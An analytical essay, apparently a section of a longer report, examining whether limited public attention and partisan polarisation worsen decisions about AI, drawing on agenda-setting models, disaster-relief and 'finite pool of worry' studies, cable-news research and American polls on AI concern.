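# Public attention, political polarisation and the quality of decisions about AI

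## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Governments have started to make rules for artificial intelligence (AI), such as what developers must disclose and which computer chips companies may sell abroad. Many people who work on AI think societies are making these decisions badly because they focus on the wrong things. They think partisan quarrels take up attention that should go to AI, and that politicians who do address AI treat it as another partisan quarrel. Political scientists have studied attention and polarisation for decades, but mostly in the United States and mostly on subjects other than AI.

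Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a plain version of the complaint in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks a competent security official would probably call powerful AI the most serious threat to a country in a century. Yet he wrote that many American policymakers see nothing to worry about, "when they are not distracted entirely by the usual tired old hot-button issues". He also thought the more sensational warnings of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable, and that the subject was bound to become "culturally polarized and therefore gridlocked".

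The writer Tim Urban made a related argument in *What's wrong with society, and how can we fix it?* (2023), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said Americans were so absorbed in the contest between red and blue that they overlooked illiberal movements on both sides, which were weakening the country's institutions. He expected the country to make better decisions about AI, nuclear weapons and foreign policy if it pushed those movements back.

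### Four claims in one complaint

The complaint contains four claims:

1. Attention is limited, and other disputes take it from AI.
2. When AI does get attention, existing partisan disputes absorb it.
3. This makes collective decisions about AI worse.
4. A less polarised public would decide better.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. AI could lose attention to rising prices or a war, neither of which is a culture-war issue (a dispute over identity, morality or group status in which a person's position signals their political side). Claims 1 and 2 are also in slight tension, because voters tend to see an issue as pressing when politicians and journalists dwell on it, so a party fight over AI might increase attention to the subject.

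Bad policy can also have causes other than distraction or partisanship. Amodei himself argues that even the simplest restraints on AI struggle to pass because trillions of dollars a year are at stake. If money is the obstacle, a calmer and more attentive public might change little. Claim 4 also does not follow from claim 3, because a public can agree on a bad policy.

Amodei and Urban also differ in whose attention they mean. Amodei is writing about policymakers. He grants in a footnote that the public is already very concerned about AI, but adds that this concern has not yet changed policy. Urban was talking about citizens. A poll showing that voters worry about AI would therefore count against a complaint about the public, but not against Amodei's.

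People who share the complaint disagree about which discussion of AI is the serious one. Writers on AI safety usually rank loss of control over AI systems, or their use for mass destruction, highest. Scholars of present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, often reply that talk of extinction is itself the distraction. People who make the complaint can also face it. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objected that Amodei's essay ranks the environmental damage done by data centres below speculative threats to the species, and took his "hot-button issues" to include their use of water and energy. The essay never specifies which issues he meant. It mentions water separately, in the footnote on public opinion, where he calls the worry misguided because the amounts are not significant. Readers similarly told Urban that he was spending his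 effort on "wokeness" while the country faced bigger dangers, including AI.

### Salience and concern

Issue salience is how prominent an issue is in politics, or in people's minds when they decide what matters. Concern is how worried people say they are about the issue when asked. Surveys on AI often measure concern, and readers often mistake it for salience.

The difference is easiest to see with some arithmetic from Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*. He separates the importance of an issue, meaning the weight it carries in a person's political judgements, from the degree to which it is a problem, meaning the gap between what the person wants and what they are getting. Multiplying the two shows how important a problem the issue is to that person:

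$$IP_{ij} = b_{ij}\,|S_{ij} - Q_j|^x$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to issue $j$, and each person's weights add up to 1. $S_{ij}$ is what the person wants on that issue, $Q_j$ is what policy or events deliver, and the exponent $x$, usually 1 or 2, sets how fast the problem grows as the gap between the two widens. A person's "most important problem" is the issue with the highest product of weight and problem size.

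Imagine a voter called Maria, who is very worried about AI. With invented numbers and an exponent of 1, her politics might look like this:

| Issue | Weight | Gap (0 to 10) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.50 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Health care | 0.30 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Immigration | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| AI | 0.05 | 9 | 0.45 |

Maria will tell a pollster that she is "very" worried about AI, and of all the issues on her list, AI is the one furthest from what she wants. If the pollster asks her to name the country's most important problem, she will say, just as honestly, that it is prices, and prices decide her vote.

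Now suppose the government halves the gap between its position and hers on immigration, from 4 to 2. AI moves up to third place, even though nothing has changed about AI or her opinion of it. The reverse happens when another issue gets worse, so a fall in AI's rank doesn't prove that people have stopped caring about it. The requirement that the weights add up to 1 is also somewhat suspect, because it builds into the formula an assumption close to claim 1, that AI can gain importance only if something else loses it.

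Maria's priorities are ordinary. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* reports on an American survey that has included an open question about the most important problem since 2023. Inflation came first in every wave, but only 6.1 to 7.5 per cent of respondents named it, partly because the survey counts "economy" and "cost of living" as separate answers.

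Researchers have no good way to measure the weights. Wlezien pointed out that the standard survey question, which asks for the most important problem, mixes importance with how badly things are going. Pollsters have tried asking for the most important "issue" instead, but Jennings and Wlezien found in British data that the answers were strikingly similar. *New Measures of Issue Salience*, by Niemi and Bartels, tested questions that ask people directly how much an issue matters to them. In American surveys from 1979 and 1980, the issues voters rated as important weighed no more heavily in their votes than the rest. So Maria's vote is better evidence of what is salient to her than what she says, though even her vote may owe more to party habit than to prices.

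An issue with low salience among the general public can still matter politically. Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing for the political science site Good Authority (2024), point to "issue publics", small groups of people who care intensely about one subject. Their members protest, give money and write to officials, and on gun control in the United States they have blocked measures that majorities support.

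### Two kinds of polarisation

Issue polarisation is the distance between the positions that supporters of different parties take on a question. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of supporters of the other party, whatever the issue. A Democrat and a Republican can want the same law on AI and still dislike and distrust each other.

The American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, covers both feelings about the parties and views on issues, so the two kinds of polarisation can be compared over several decades. Respondents rate the parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one grew from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means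 clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to sort respondents into two like-minded groups based on their answers to 14 policy questions, without regard to party. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance between the groups rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024.

The distance on issues and affective polarisation both rose over the whole period, but at different times. Between 1988 and 2008 the distance on issues stayed roughly flat, while ratings of the opposing party fell steeply. Between 2012 and 2016 positions kept moving apart, but affective polarisation fell because people had cooled towards their own party rather than warmed to the other. Young and colleagues found a similar widening on issues from 2008 to 2020 when they compared self-declared Democrats and Republicans, so the result does not depend on how the algorithm drew its groups. The distance on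 issues dipped slightly between 2020 and 2024, but the ratings show no matching fall in dislike. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) puts the average rating of the other party in live interviews at 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024.

*What About Affective Polarization?* (Fiorina, 2024) questions whether these ratings measure dislike. Fiorina argues that researchers adopted the thermometer before checking what it measures, and that a low score may only reflect disagreement over policy. He also suspects that many respondents exaggerate their answers to cheer for their own party. In one survey he cites, from the north-eastern United States, 19 per cent of respondents said they would be upset if their child married a Democrat and 32 per cent if the child married a Republican, but between 17 and 20 per cent of baseball fans said the same about a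 fan of a rival team. This is a good reason to distrust words like "hatred", but a weaker reason to dismiss the whole phenomenon. When Iyengar and Westwood asked people to choose between two applicants for a college scholarship, about four in five partisans picked the one from their own party, and a better-qualified applicant from the other party never had more than a 30 per cent chance of being chosen.

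The American pattern may not hold in other countries. Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, concludes from earlier comparisons that the rise in affective polarisation in the United States has no parallel in other democracies. Young and colleagues looked at repeated surveys from 76 countries and found no clear evidence that polarisation on issues has increased worldwide.

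In claim 4, "a less polarised public" could mean one whose parties agree more about AI, or one whose members can disagree about AI without despising each other. Something that increases agreement may not reduce hostility.

### Alignment and content moderation

Alignment is the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still make mistakes through ignorance or lack of skill.

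In AI, content moderation means the rules and training that determine what a system may say, often to protect a company's reputation. A chatbot that declines to tell a crude joke is following such rules, and its refusal is very weak evidence of what it would do if left alone with a long and important task.

People confuse the two in public argument. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned, in a passage quoted by Stephen Casper, that they might come to equate alignment with "making AI systems inoffensive".

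### What would count as a better decision

Claims 3 and 4 need a standard for a good decision. Decisions about AI are hard to judge by their results, which may be slow to appear and hard to interpret. If a country passes a strict law and no disaster follows, supporters will say the law worked and opponents will say it was unnecessary. It is easier to judge how a society reaches its decisions and what it does afterwards. Four tests are useful: whether the decision responds to evidence, whether effort goes to the larger problems, whether mistakes get corrected, and whether the people affected accept the process.

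Decision-makers must be able to say what would change their minds if they are to respond to evidence. Amodei favours limited rules now and stronger ones if the signs of danger grow, and he insists that an honest search must also be able to find evidence of safety. Urban describes the failure to stay open to evidence as thinking like an attorney, who may appear to weigh the evidence but has a client to defend and will not change sides.

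The test of effort is the hardest to apply fairly because it requires ranking problems, and AI safety writers and scholars of present harms disagree about the ranking. An observer can still ask whether a government had any reasons for its priorities or simply took up whatever was in the news.

Correcting mistakes matters more than usual in AI policy because the field moves so fast. Amodei admits that Anthropic, in its voluntary safety rules, repeatedly drew lines that seemed important at the time and later looked silly. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, complains that governments adopt supposed solutions and then hardly ever check whether they worked. Affective polarisation could plausibly make this worse. According to *The Nature of Affective Polarization* (2021), it encourages citizens to judge politicians and outcomes in emotional and biased ways, which weakens their ability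 to hold leaders to account. That argument is about politics in general and may not hold for AI policy.

Acceptance mainly concerns people who wanted a different rule. They may still put up with the one they got if they think they had a fair hearing. Their acceptance does not make the rule wise, because a fair process can still produce a bad rule.

These tests can conflict. A small body of experts might revise its rules within weeks of a new finding, while the workers and towns affected by them never accept its authority. A long public consultation might win their acceptance but finish after the technology has changed. The conflict is sharpest over existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Light rules that governments tighten as they learn make sense for harms a society can survive and study. An existential catastrophe would leave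 no chance to try again, so people who take that risk seriously have a reason to act before the evidence is in. Those who doubt the risk will see such action as a failure to wait for evidence.

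## How issues compete for public attention

Other disputes can take attention away from AI only if attention is so limited that one issue gains at another's expense. Researchers have tested this idea on wars, recessions, disasters and a pandemic. They study agendas, the short lists of issues that the public, the media or a legislature focuses on at a given time. They also look for crowding out, where a rise in attention to one issue causes a fall in attention to another.

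### Why agendas are short

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu (1992) reported that an American network newscast ran for about 22 minutes without advertisements, which left room for 12 to 15 stories. The front page of The New York Times held seven or eight. Cable channels and newsletters had by then added a great deal of material, but Zhu saw little evidence that they had increased the number of issues covered, and people had no more hours in the day to follow the news. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named only four or five.

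Legislatures run short of time too. A committee can hold only so many hearings, and in the US Congress a bill dies if it hasn't passed by the end of the two-year term. Agencies and subcommittees can work on hundreds of subjects at once, but a president or a party leader can't. Zhu quotes the political scientist Robert Eyestone, who observed that politicians "often prefer to deal with one problem at a time".

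Zhu thought the limit on the public's attention mattered most, and that it was emotional as well as mental. He used the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk's term "surplus compassion" for the concern people have left after dealing with the problems that affect them directly. In a recession, people have less of it for events abroad.

### Cycles, rivals and jumps

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how an issue rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages. First, a problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only experts and a few campaigners care. Second, some event alarms the public, which is briefly confident that the country can fix the problem. Third, people discover what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored and another issue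 begins to alarm the public. Fifth, the problem enters a long period of little attention, with occasional bursts of interest. Downs meant the cycle to describe only problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit most people, and stop being exciting to watch.

The period after public attention fades can still be useful, because agencies founded when concern was highest often remain. Peters and Hogwood (1985) compared the issue-attention cycle with the record of US federal organisations and found that activity such as founding or replacing agencies usually peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards.

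Downs's cycle describes what happens to an issue without fully explaining why. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued in *AIDS in the 1980s* that an issue moves through the stages, or gets stuck in one, because of the other issues competing with it for attention.

Zhu put that competition into an equation. Let $P$ be the percentage of people who name the main issue as the country's most important problem, and $M$ the number of news stories about it. For each rival issue $i$, $Q_i$ is the percentage who name that rival and $N_i$ is the number of stories about it. The change in $P$ from one week to the next is then:

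$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(M_{t-1}\,Q_{i,t-1}\right) - c\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(N_{i,t-1}\,P_{t-1}\right)$$

The left-hand sum represents recruitment, in which stories about the main issue attract people who were concerned about something else. This sum grows with the number of stories and the number of people available to recruit. The right-hand sum represents defection, in which stories about rival issues draw away the main issue's followers. The constants $b$ and $c$ set how strongly people respond.

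Suppose that 5 per cent of people name AI and 20 per cent name immigration, that last week brought 10 stories about AI and 30 about immigration, and that $b$ and $c$ are both 0.01. AI gains 0.01 × 10 × 20 = 2 percentage points and loses 0.01 × 30 × 5 = 1.5, so its share rises to 5.5 per cent. This happens even though AI had a third as many stories, because four times as many people could switch to AI as could switch away from it. If the coverage stays the same, AI's share levels off at 6.25 per cent.

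Zhu tested the equation on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, using polls and news from June 1990 to April 1991. As he predicted, the deficit and the war each took followers from the other, with coefficients of about 0.53 and 0.47. The deficit gained followers around the government shutdown of October 1990, and the war gained them after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting drew near.

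Contrary to the theory, news about the deficit or the war made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. Zhu counts four of his six relationships as support for the theory, but two of those four were statistically indistinguishable from zero. He also had only 16 polls, and filled in the other weeks by drawing straight lines between them. The survey question creates some of the competition, since people who name one "most important problem" are not naming another.

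Some evidence of displacement comes from outside the United States. Jang and Park's *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda* followed South Korean Twitter, blogs and online news for four months after the Sewol ferry disaster of 2014. It found that attention to one part of the agenda displaced attention to another.

In Zhu's equation, attention shifts smoothly from week to week. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that in government it tends to jump. They argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that officials who are busy with other things ignore most of the warning signs about an issue until something forces them to look, and then respond all at once. Their evidence includes yearly changes in American government spending. If officials had adjusted each programme in proportion to the news about it, the changes should have roughly followed a bell curve. Instead,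 there were more tiny and enormous changes than a bell curve would predict, and fewer moderate ones. If this is right, an issue's low position this year is a poor guide to its position after the next shock.

### The arithmetic of shares

A much simpler model is enough to show what crowding out would mean for AI. Give each issue a weight for how strongly it pulls on people's attention, and divide by the total:

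$$s_{AI} = \frac{w_{AI}}{w_{AI} + w_{rest}}$$

Unlike the weights in Wlezien's formula, these can be any size, and only the shares have to add up to 1. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | AI's weight | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary month | 1 | 19 | 5.0% |
| A war begins, with weight 10 | 1 | 29 | 3.3% |
| AI wins back its old share during the war | 1.53 | 29 | 5.0% |
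| No war, and culture-war issues of weight 4 vanish | 1 | 15 | 6.3% |

When the war starts, AI's share of public attention falls by a third, from 5 per cent to about 3.3 per cent, though nobody cares less about AI. Its pull on attention has to grow by about 53 per cent to bring the share back to 5 per cent. Campaigners could therefore increase that pull more than ever before and still seem to be failing, because AI's share would remain below 5 per cent if the increase were any smaller.

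In the example in the last row, culture-war issues take a fifth of all attention and then disappear overnight. AI gains only 1.25 percentage points, because the freed attention spreads across all the remaining issues in proportion to their weight. This weakens the case for blaming the culture war for the lack of attention to AI. Anyone who expects a larger gain needs a reason to think AI would receive more than its proportional share.

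Zhu's equation leads to the same formula under three simplifying assumptions: $b$ equals $c$, everyone is concerned about something, and coverage stays constant. Recruitment and defection then balance when an issue's share of public concern equals its share of the news.

The model leaves out at least two things. First, the total amount of attention can grow. If a war makes people follow 50% more news, AI can get as many minutes of attention as before even though its share falls. Second, news about one issue can increase attention to another. In the model, every issue loses attention in proportion, but in Zhu's study the recession gained attention from news about issues that were supposed to compete with it. AI could gain in the same way from a war fought with autonomous weapons, or from a slump that people blame on automation.

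### What disasters lose to the Olympics

Crowding out is hard to prove because serious events get both more news coverage and more government action, so the two would rise together even if coverage had no effect on policy. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, the economists Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) got around this by looking for things that change how much coverage an event gets without changing the event itself. The Olympics, for example, compete with a flood for news coverage but don't affect how severe the flood is.

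In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine massacre. The US networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government. A storm of similar size had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less breaking news. It made the evening news, and two days later the American ambassador declared it a disaster, the step that releases relief.

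Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American network news covered about 10 per cent of them, and the government's Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19 per cent. They measured competition from other news by whether a disaster happened around the time of an Olympic Games, and by "news pressure", the minutes of evening newscasts taken up by their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The top three stories took up 16 and a half minutes on the night of the O. J. Simpson verdict, the most of any night in 1995. They controlled for differences between countries, years, months and types of disaster.

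A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be covered in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These effects are big given that only a tenth of disasters get covered.

This is strong causal evidence that unrelated news can push a story off the air, and good evidence that policy suffers as a result, though the size of the effect on policy is less certain. Coverage makes little difference to a catastrophic earthquake, which gets relief anyway, or to a small landslide, which gets none. For disasters between these extremes, which make the news only when little else is happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by an estimated 68 percentage points or so (standard error 25). The average effect across all disasters is probably no more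 than 16 points.

When Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics alone, their estimate was 110 percentage points, but a probability can't change by more than 100. That may be noise, or the Games may distract officials directly rather than through the news. To check for this direct effect, they left out the summer Games that caused political disputes, such as the boycotted ones of 1980 and 1984, and the link between the Games and relief was just as strong.

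The study also found that television networks were around 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The researchers had expected that viewers might instead tire of disasters. This suggests that an alarming AI incident might help the next one get into the news.

Media coverage can easily influence disaster relief, since an ambassador could release the first $25,000 with a single declaration. A law on AI takes months and has to get past lobbyists, so losing a few days of coverage may matter much less.

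### Attention and worry during the pandemic

Public attention to an issue is different from concern about it. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support this, because concern about climate change fell as economic fears grew. Researchers were later able to test the idea on a far larger shock, the COVID-19 pandemic.

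Weber was part of the team that used the COVID-19 pandemic to test the idea of a finite pool of worry in the United States, Italy and China. Their paper, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, and that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

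*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) reports early results from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. When a person became more worried about COVID-19, they tended to become more worried about climate change too. Attention to climate change and terrorism fell, while attention to unemployment and the economy rose, much as concern about the recession had in Zhu's data.

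British evidence is similar. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent of respondents chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

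Yet Evensen and colleagues also found, in a sample of nearly 124 million UK tweets, that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. The simple share model can't explain such a large fall. Tweets containing "covid" made up only 1.5 per cent of the total, so adding them to the usual tweets would have lowered the share for "climate" only to about 0.143 per cent. Many pandemic tweets must have used other words, but the difference is so large that people probably did write less about the climate. Some might have done so anyway, since 2019 had been a year of mass climate protests.

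Neither team had a comparison group that escaped the pandemic, so they can't rule out that something else kept worry from falling. Evensen and colleagues considered the protests, the Australian wildfires and Britain's new commitment to cut its net carbon emissions to zero. They found that hearing about the events on their list, including the protests and the fires, wasn't linked to a change in how serious people thought the problem was.

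*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), by contrast, reports that expressions of fear and anxiety in nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022 declined when COVID-19 surged, most strongly in 2020. But tweets are an unreliable measure of private worry. If frightened members of the public stop tweeting about climate change and professionals continue, the average tweet will sound calmer even if nobody has calmed down. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid that problem, so they deserve more weight here.

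Attention therefore seems much easier to displace than worry. Even if polls show steady concern about AI, other issues may have crowded it out of public attention. People may be just as worried about AI as they were last year but have stopped reading about it, talking about it or writing to their representatives.

Worry about AI may not hold up as well as worry about climate change did. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry during the decade after the 2008 recession. AI has been a public concern for less time, so worry about it may be more like worry about climate change in 2008, which the recession did seem to reduce.

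### Do culture-war issues have an advantage?

Stories unrelated to the culture war, such as the Olympics or a virus outbreak, can also displace other news. Culture-war issues deserve special blame only if they attract more attention than their importance explains. The best evidence that they do comes from American television.

Noy and Rao (2026), in *The Business of the Culture War*, compared politicians' campaign advertisements with cable news coverage. Politicians mostly talked about the economy, while cable news talked about culture. Levine cites some of their figures in *the Democratic Party and the media environment*. In the 2016 election cycle, about three-quarters of political advertising dealt with the economy, compared with a quarter of cable coverage. Since 2000, cable news has been almost ten times as likely as candidates to discuss LGBTQ issues, and candidates have been almost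 ten times as likely as cable news to discuss corporate taxes.

Noy and Rao attribute the difference to what candidates and television channels are trying to win. In an election tied at 100 votes each, a candidate who persuades one of the opponent's voters to switch leads by 101 to 99, while a candidate who brings out one new voter leads by only 101 to 100, so "poaching" a voter is worth twice as much as "mobilising" one. A television channel gains one viewer whether that person was watching a rival news channel or no news. A 24-hour news channel spends most of its day competing with sport, films and sitcoms, so it needs material that appeals to people who would otherwise not watch news.

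To find out what that material is, they used second-by-second household viewing data from smart TVs and set-top boxes. They compared the same programme in the same time slot on days when it covered different subjects. When a show turned from culture to economics, fewer viewers left for rival news channels, but more left for entertainment or switched off. Cultural segments kept more viewers overall.

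This comes close to a causal result. The remaining weakness is that producers choose their subjects partly in response to the day's events. A show may lead with culture on days when the cultural story is especially gripping, which makes it hard to know whether viewers stayed for the type of issue or for that particular story.

The other half of the argument, that this coverage changes politics, was tested with a stronger research design. Cable companies gave Fox News and MSNBC different channel numbers in different places, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. People flicking through channels reach low numbers first, so they watched more Fox News where it had a low number. Noy and Rao used those differences to estimate the effect of exposure to cable news. More exposure led residents to name cultural problems over economic ones as the country's most important, and candidates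 to run more advertisements about culture.

They haven't settled on how large the effect is. In their interview with Grossmann (2025), *How media incentives stoked the culture war*, Rao attributed around a third of the rise of cultural issues since 1996 to cable news. In a rough calculation in their July 2026 slides, Fox News and MSNBC account for 106 per cent of the growth of cultural issues among voters' priorities between 2000 and 2022, and 93 per cent of their growth in advertisements. (A figure above 100 means that cultural issues would have lost ground without the two channels.) The slightly different periods seem unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The direction of the effect is much better supported than any of these numbers.

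The "cultural" category in this research is also broad. It includes crime and terrorism as well as race and gender, so a viewer who keeps watching a story about a murder isn't necessarily interested in culture-war issues. The research mainly compares cultural coverage with economic coverage, so it can't show whether a segment about AI would lose viewers. Viewers might switch away from a discussion of chip exports but keep watching a story about chatbots and children.

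Partisan content is also concentrated on some of these subjects. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a study of American television from 2013 to 2025, partisanship on cable was highest on topics such as abortion, climate change and immigration, while the broadcast networks stayed close to neutral on all topics. The finance researcher Diego Garcia and two colleagues examined captions from six cable networks between 2012 and 2024. In the University of Colorado's *Selling anger* (2025), Garcia says that the networks now prefer to talk about the opposing party rather than their own side's candidates, unlike 15 or 20 years ago.

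Hostility to the other party also seems to draw attention online. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each additional word referring to the other side, such as a politician's name or "far-right", was associated with about 67 per cent higher odds that people would share the post. For members of Congress, the increase ranged from 58 to 180 per cent, depending on the party and platform. Words about the writer's own side were linked to sharing much more weakly and less consistently. Posts about the other side also drew far more "angry" reactions.

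These are correlations, so they can't establish the causal claim in the title. One of the most widely shared liberal posts in the data announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. It counts as a post about the other side, but people would have shared that news however they felt about Republicans. The pattern also varies with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* reports that solidarity with one's own side became more predictive of engagement right after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024, and again after Joe Biden ended his campaign.

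Politicians can also try to steer public attention. Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker (2020), in *Using the president’s tweets to understand political diversion*, studied Trump's first two years as president, when Robert Mueller was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. They counted his tweets containing the words "China", "jobs" or "immigration", three of his favourite subjects. He mentioned them about one extra time for every five additional ABC News headlines about Mueller that day. Each extra mention was associated with about 0.4 fewer appearances of "Russia" or "Mueller" in the next day's New York Times.

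No such pattern appeared for Brexit or other subjects that posed no threat to Trump. But the result for The New York Times alone narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Lewandowsky and colleagues accept that their data can't establish cause. Trump may have tweeted more on days when the Mueller story was about to fade anyway. The findings are also not good evidence about culture wars in particular, since jobs and trade with China are ordinary economic subjects.

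Governments elsewhere divert attention on a larger scale. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe how, within hours of a deadly earthquake in Yunnan in 2014, Chinese media filled with coverage of a celebrity's confession to gambling and prostitution. The coverage was apparently deliberate. They also cite an estimate that the Chinese government posts around 450 million social media comments a year.

The American evidence as a whole makes it likely that culture-war issues have an advantage, at least on cable news. This may not hold in other countries. Noy and Rao cite an Ipsos survey of ten countries in which Americans were the most likely to say that culture wars divided their country.

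### How to test this on AI

None of these studies tests whether other issues crowd out AI, so the argument that they do rests on analogy with storms and the climate. Eisensee and Strömberg's method could be used to test this directly.

A researcher would start with a list of AI events whose dates nobody chose to suit the news, such as accidents caused by AI systems. Product launches would not be suitable, because companies can schedule them to avoid busy news days. The researcher would then check whether similar events got less coverage when they happened during the Olympics or when stories unrelated to AI filled the newscasts. If so, the researcher could check whether legislators held fewer hearings on the events that got less coverage, or regulators opened fewer inquiries into them.

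To test the complaint about the culture war, the researcher would also need to check whether a minute of culture-war stories on newscasts displaced more AI coverage than a minute of other stories. If it did, there would be some reason to single out the culture war. But if ten minutes on abortion displaced no more AI coverage than ten minutes on a hurricane, the culture war would be an ordinary competitor that happens to get a lot of airtime.

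The main obstacle is sample size. About 9 per cent of the disasters in the original study, 448 of them, happened around an Olympic Games. A list of 500 AI events with the same pattern would have about 45. If one event in ten normally made the news, a drop of 5 percentage points around the Games would be about one standard error, too small to tell from chance. A study of AI events therefore could not rely on the Olympics alone and would have to draw mainly on news pressure, which changes every day.

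## How much attention AI gets

Polls can show where AI stands on the public's agenda, but not whether other issues displaced it. The results depend heavily on what people are asked. In September 2026, about one in a hundred Americans named technology as the country's most important problem, while almost three in four were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

### What people name without a prompt

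Every month the polling company Gallup telephones about 1,000 American adults and asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the replies into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology".

Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) reports what people named as the most important problem each month from November 2025 to May 2026. Technology reached 1 per cent in December and April, and stayed below half a per cent in the other five months. In May, that meant at most about five of the 1,001 people interviewed. Over the same months, between 26 and 32 per cent named the government or poor leadership. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) shows technology below half a per cent again in June and July, and the running table on Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page shows it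 at 1 per cent in August and September.

Answers to an open question like this show what comes to mind first, so they reflect salience more than concern. They also change quickly with events. Almost nobody named war in the Middle East in February 2026. After the United States began military action in Iran, 5 per cent did so in March and 8 per cent in April, before the figure fell to 3 per cent by July. Immigration rose from 10 to 20 per cent between January and February, then fell to 8 per cent by May, but mentions of AI did not change comparably in any month.

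The technology category probably misses some people who have AI in mind. A person who fears losing work to a chatbot might answer "unemployment", and someone whose electricity bill rose because of a data centre might answer "the cost of living". But unemployment never drew more than 3 per cent in these months. Even if a third of those people were thinking of AI, they would add at most 1 percentage point.

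Gallup lets people name several problems, and its percentages add up to between 133% and 143%, so many people name a second one. AI is rarely that second problem either, so the low figure is not the result of limiting people to one answer.

### What people say when asked about AI

Pollsters get very different results when they bring up AI themselves. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Eighty-six per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91 per cent thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems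 until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

Both kinds of result can be true of the same person, as they were of Maria, the imaginary voter, because Quinnipiac asks how people feel about AI and Gallup asks whether AI matters more to them than anything else.

People also give nothing up by saying they are "somewhat concerned", and someone who thinks AI has a one in a hundred chance of threatening human survival could reasonably choose that answer. The result on safety standards is stronger evidence because the question mentions a downside. Still, many people would expect AI companies to bear it, and Quinnipiac did not ask whether they would put safety standards ahead of lower prices or cheaper health care.

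When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73 per cent is therefore not a measure of how many Americans share the AI safety writers' fear of losing control.

Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, has also found that regulating AI has broad support but low salience. According to an article that techyes (2026) reposted, more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos that the government should regulate AI and that its development should slow down. But AI did not come near the top when Ipsos asked people what was on their minds. Tyson's explanation, which resembles claim 1, is that "there's a certain amount of oxygen for the top issues".

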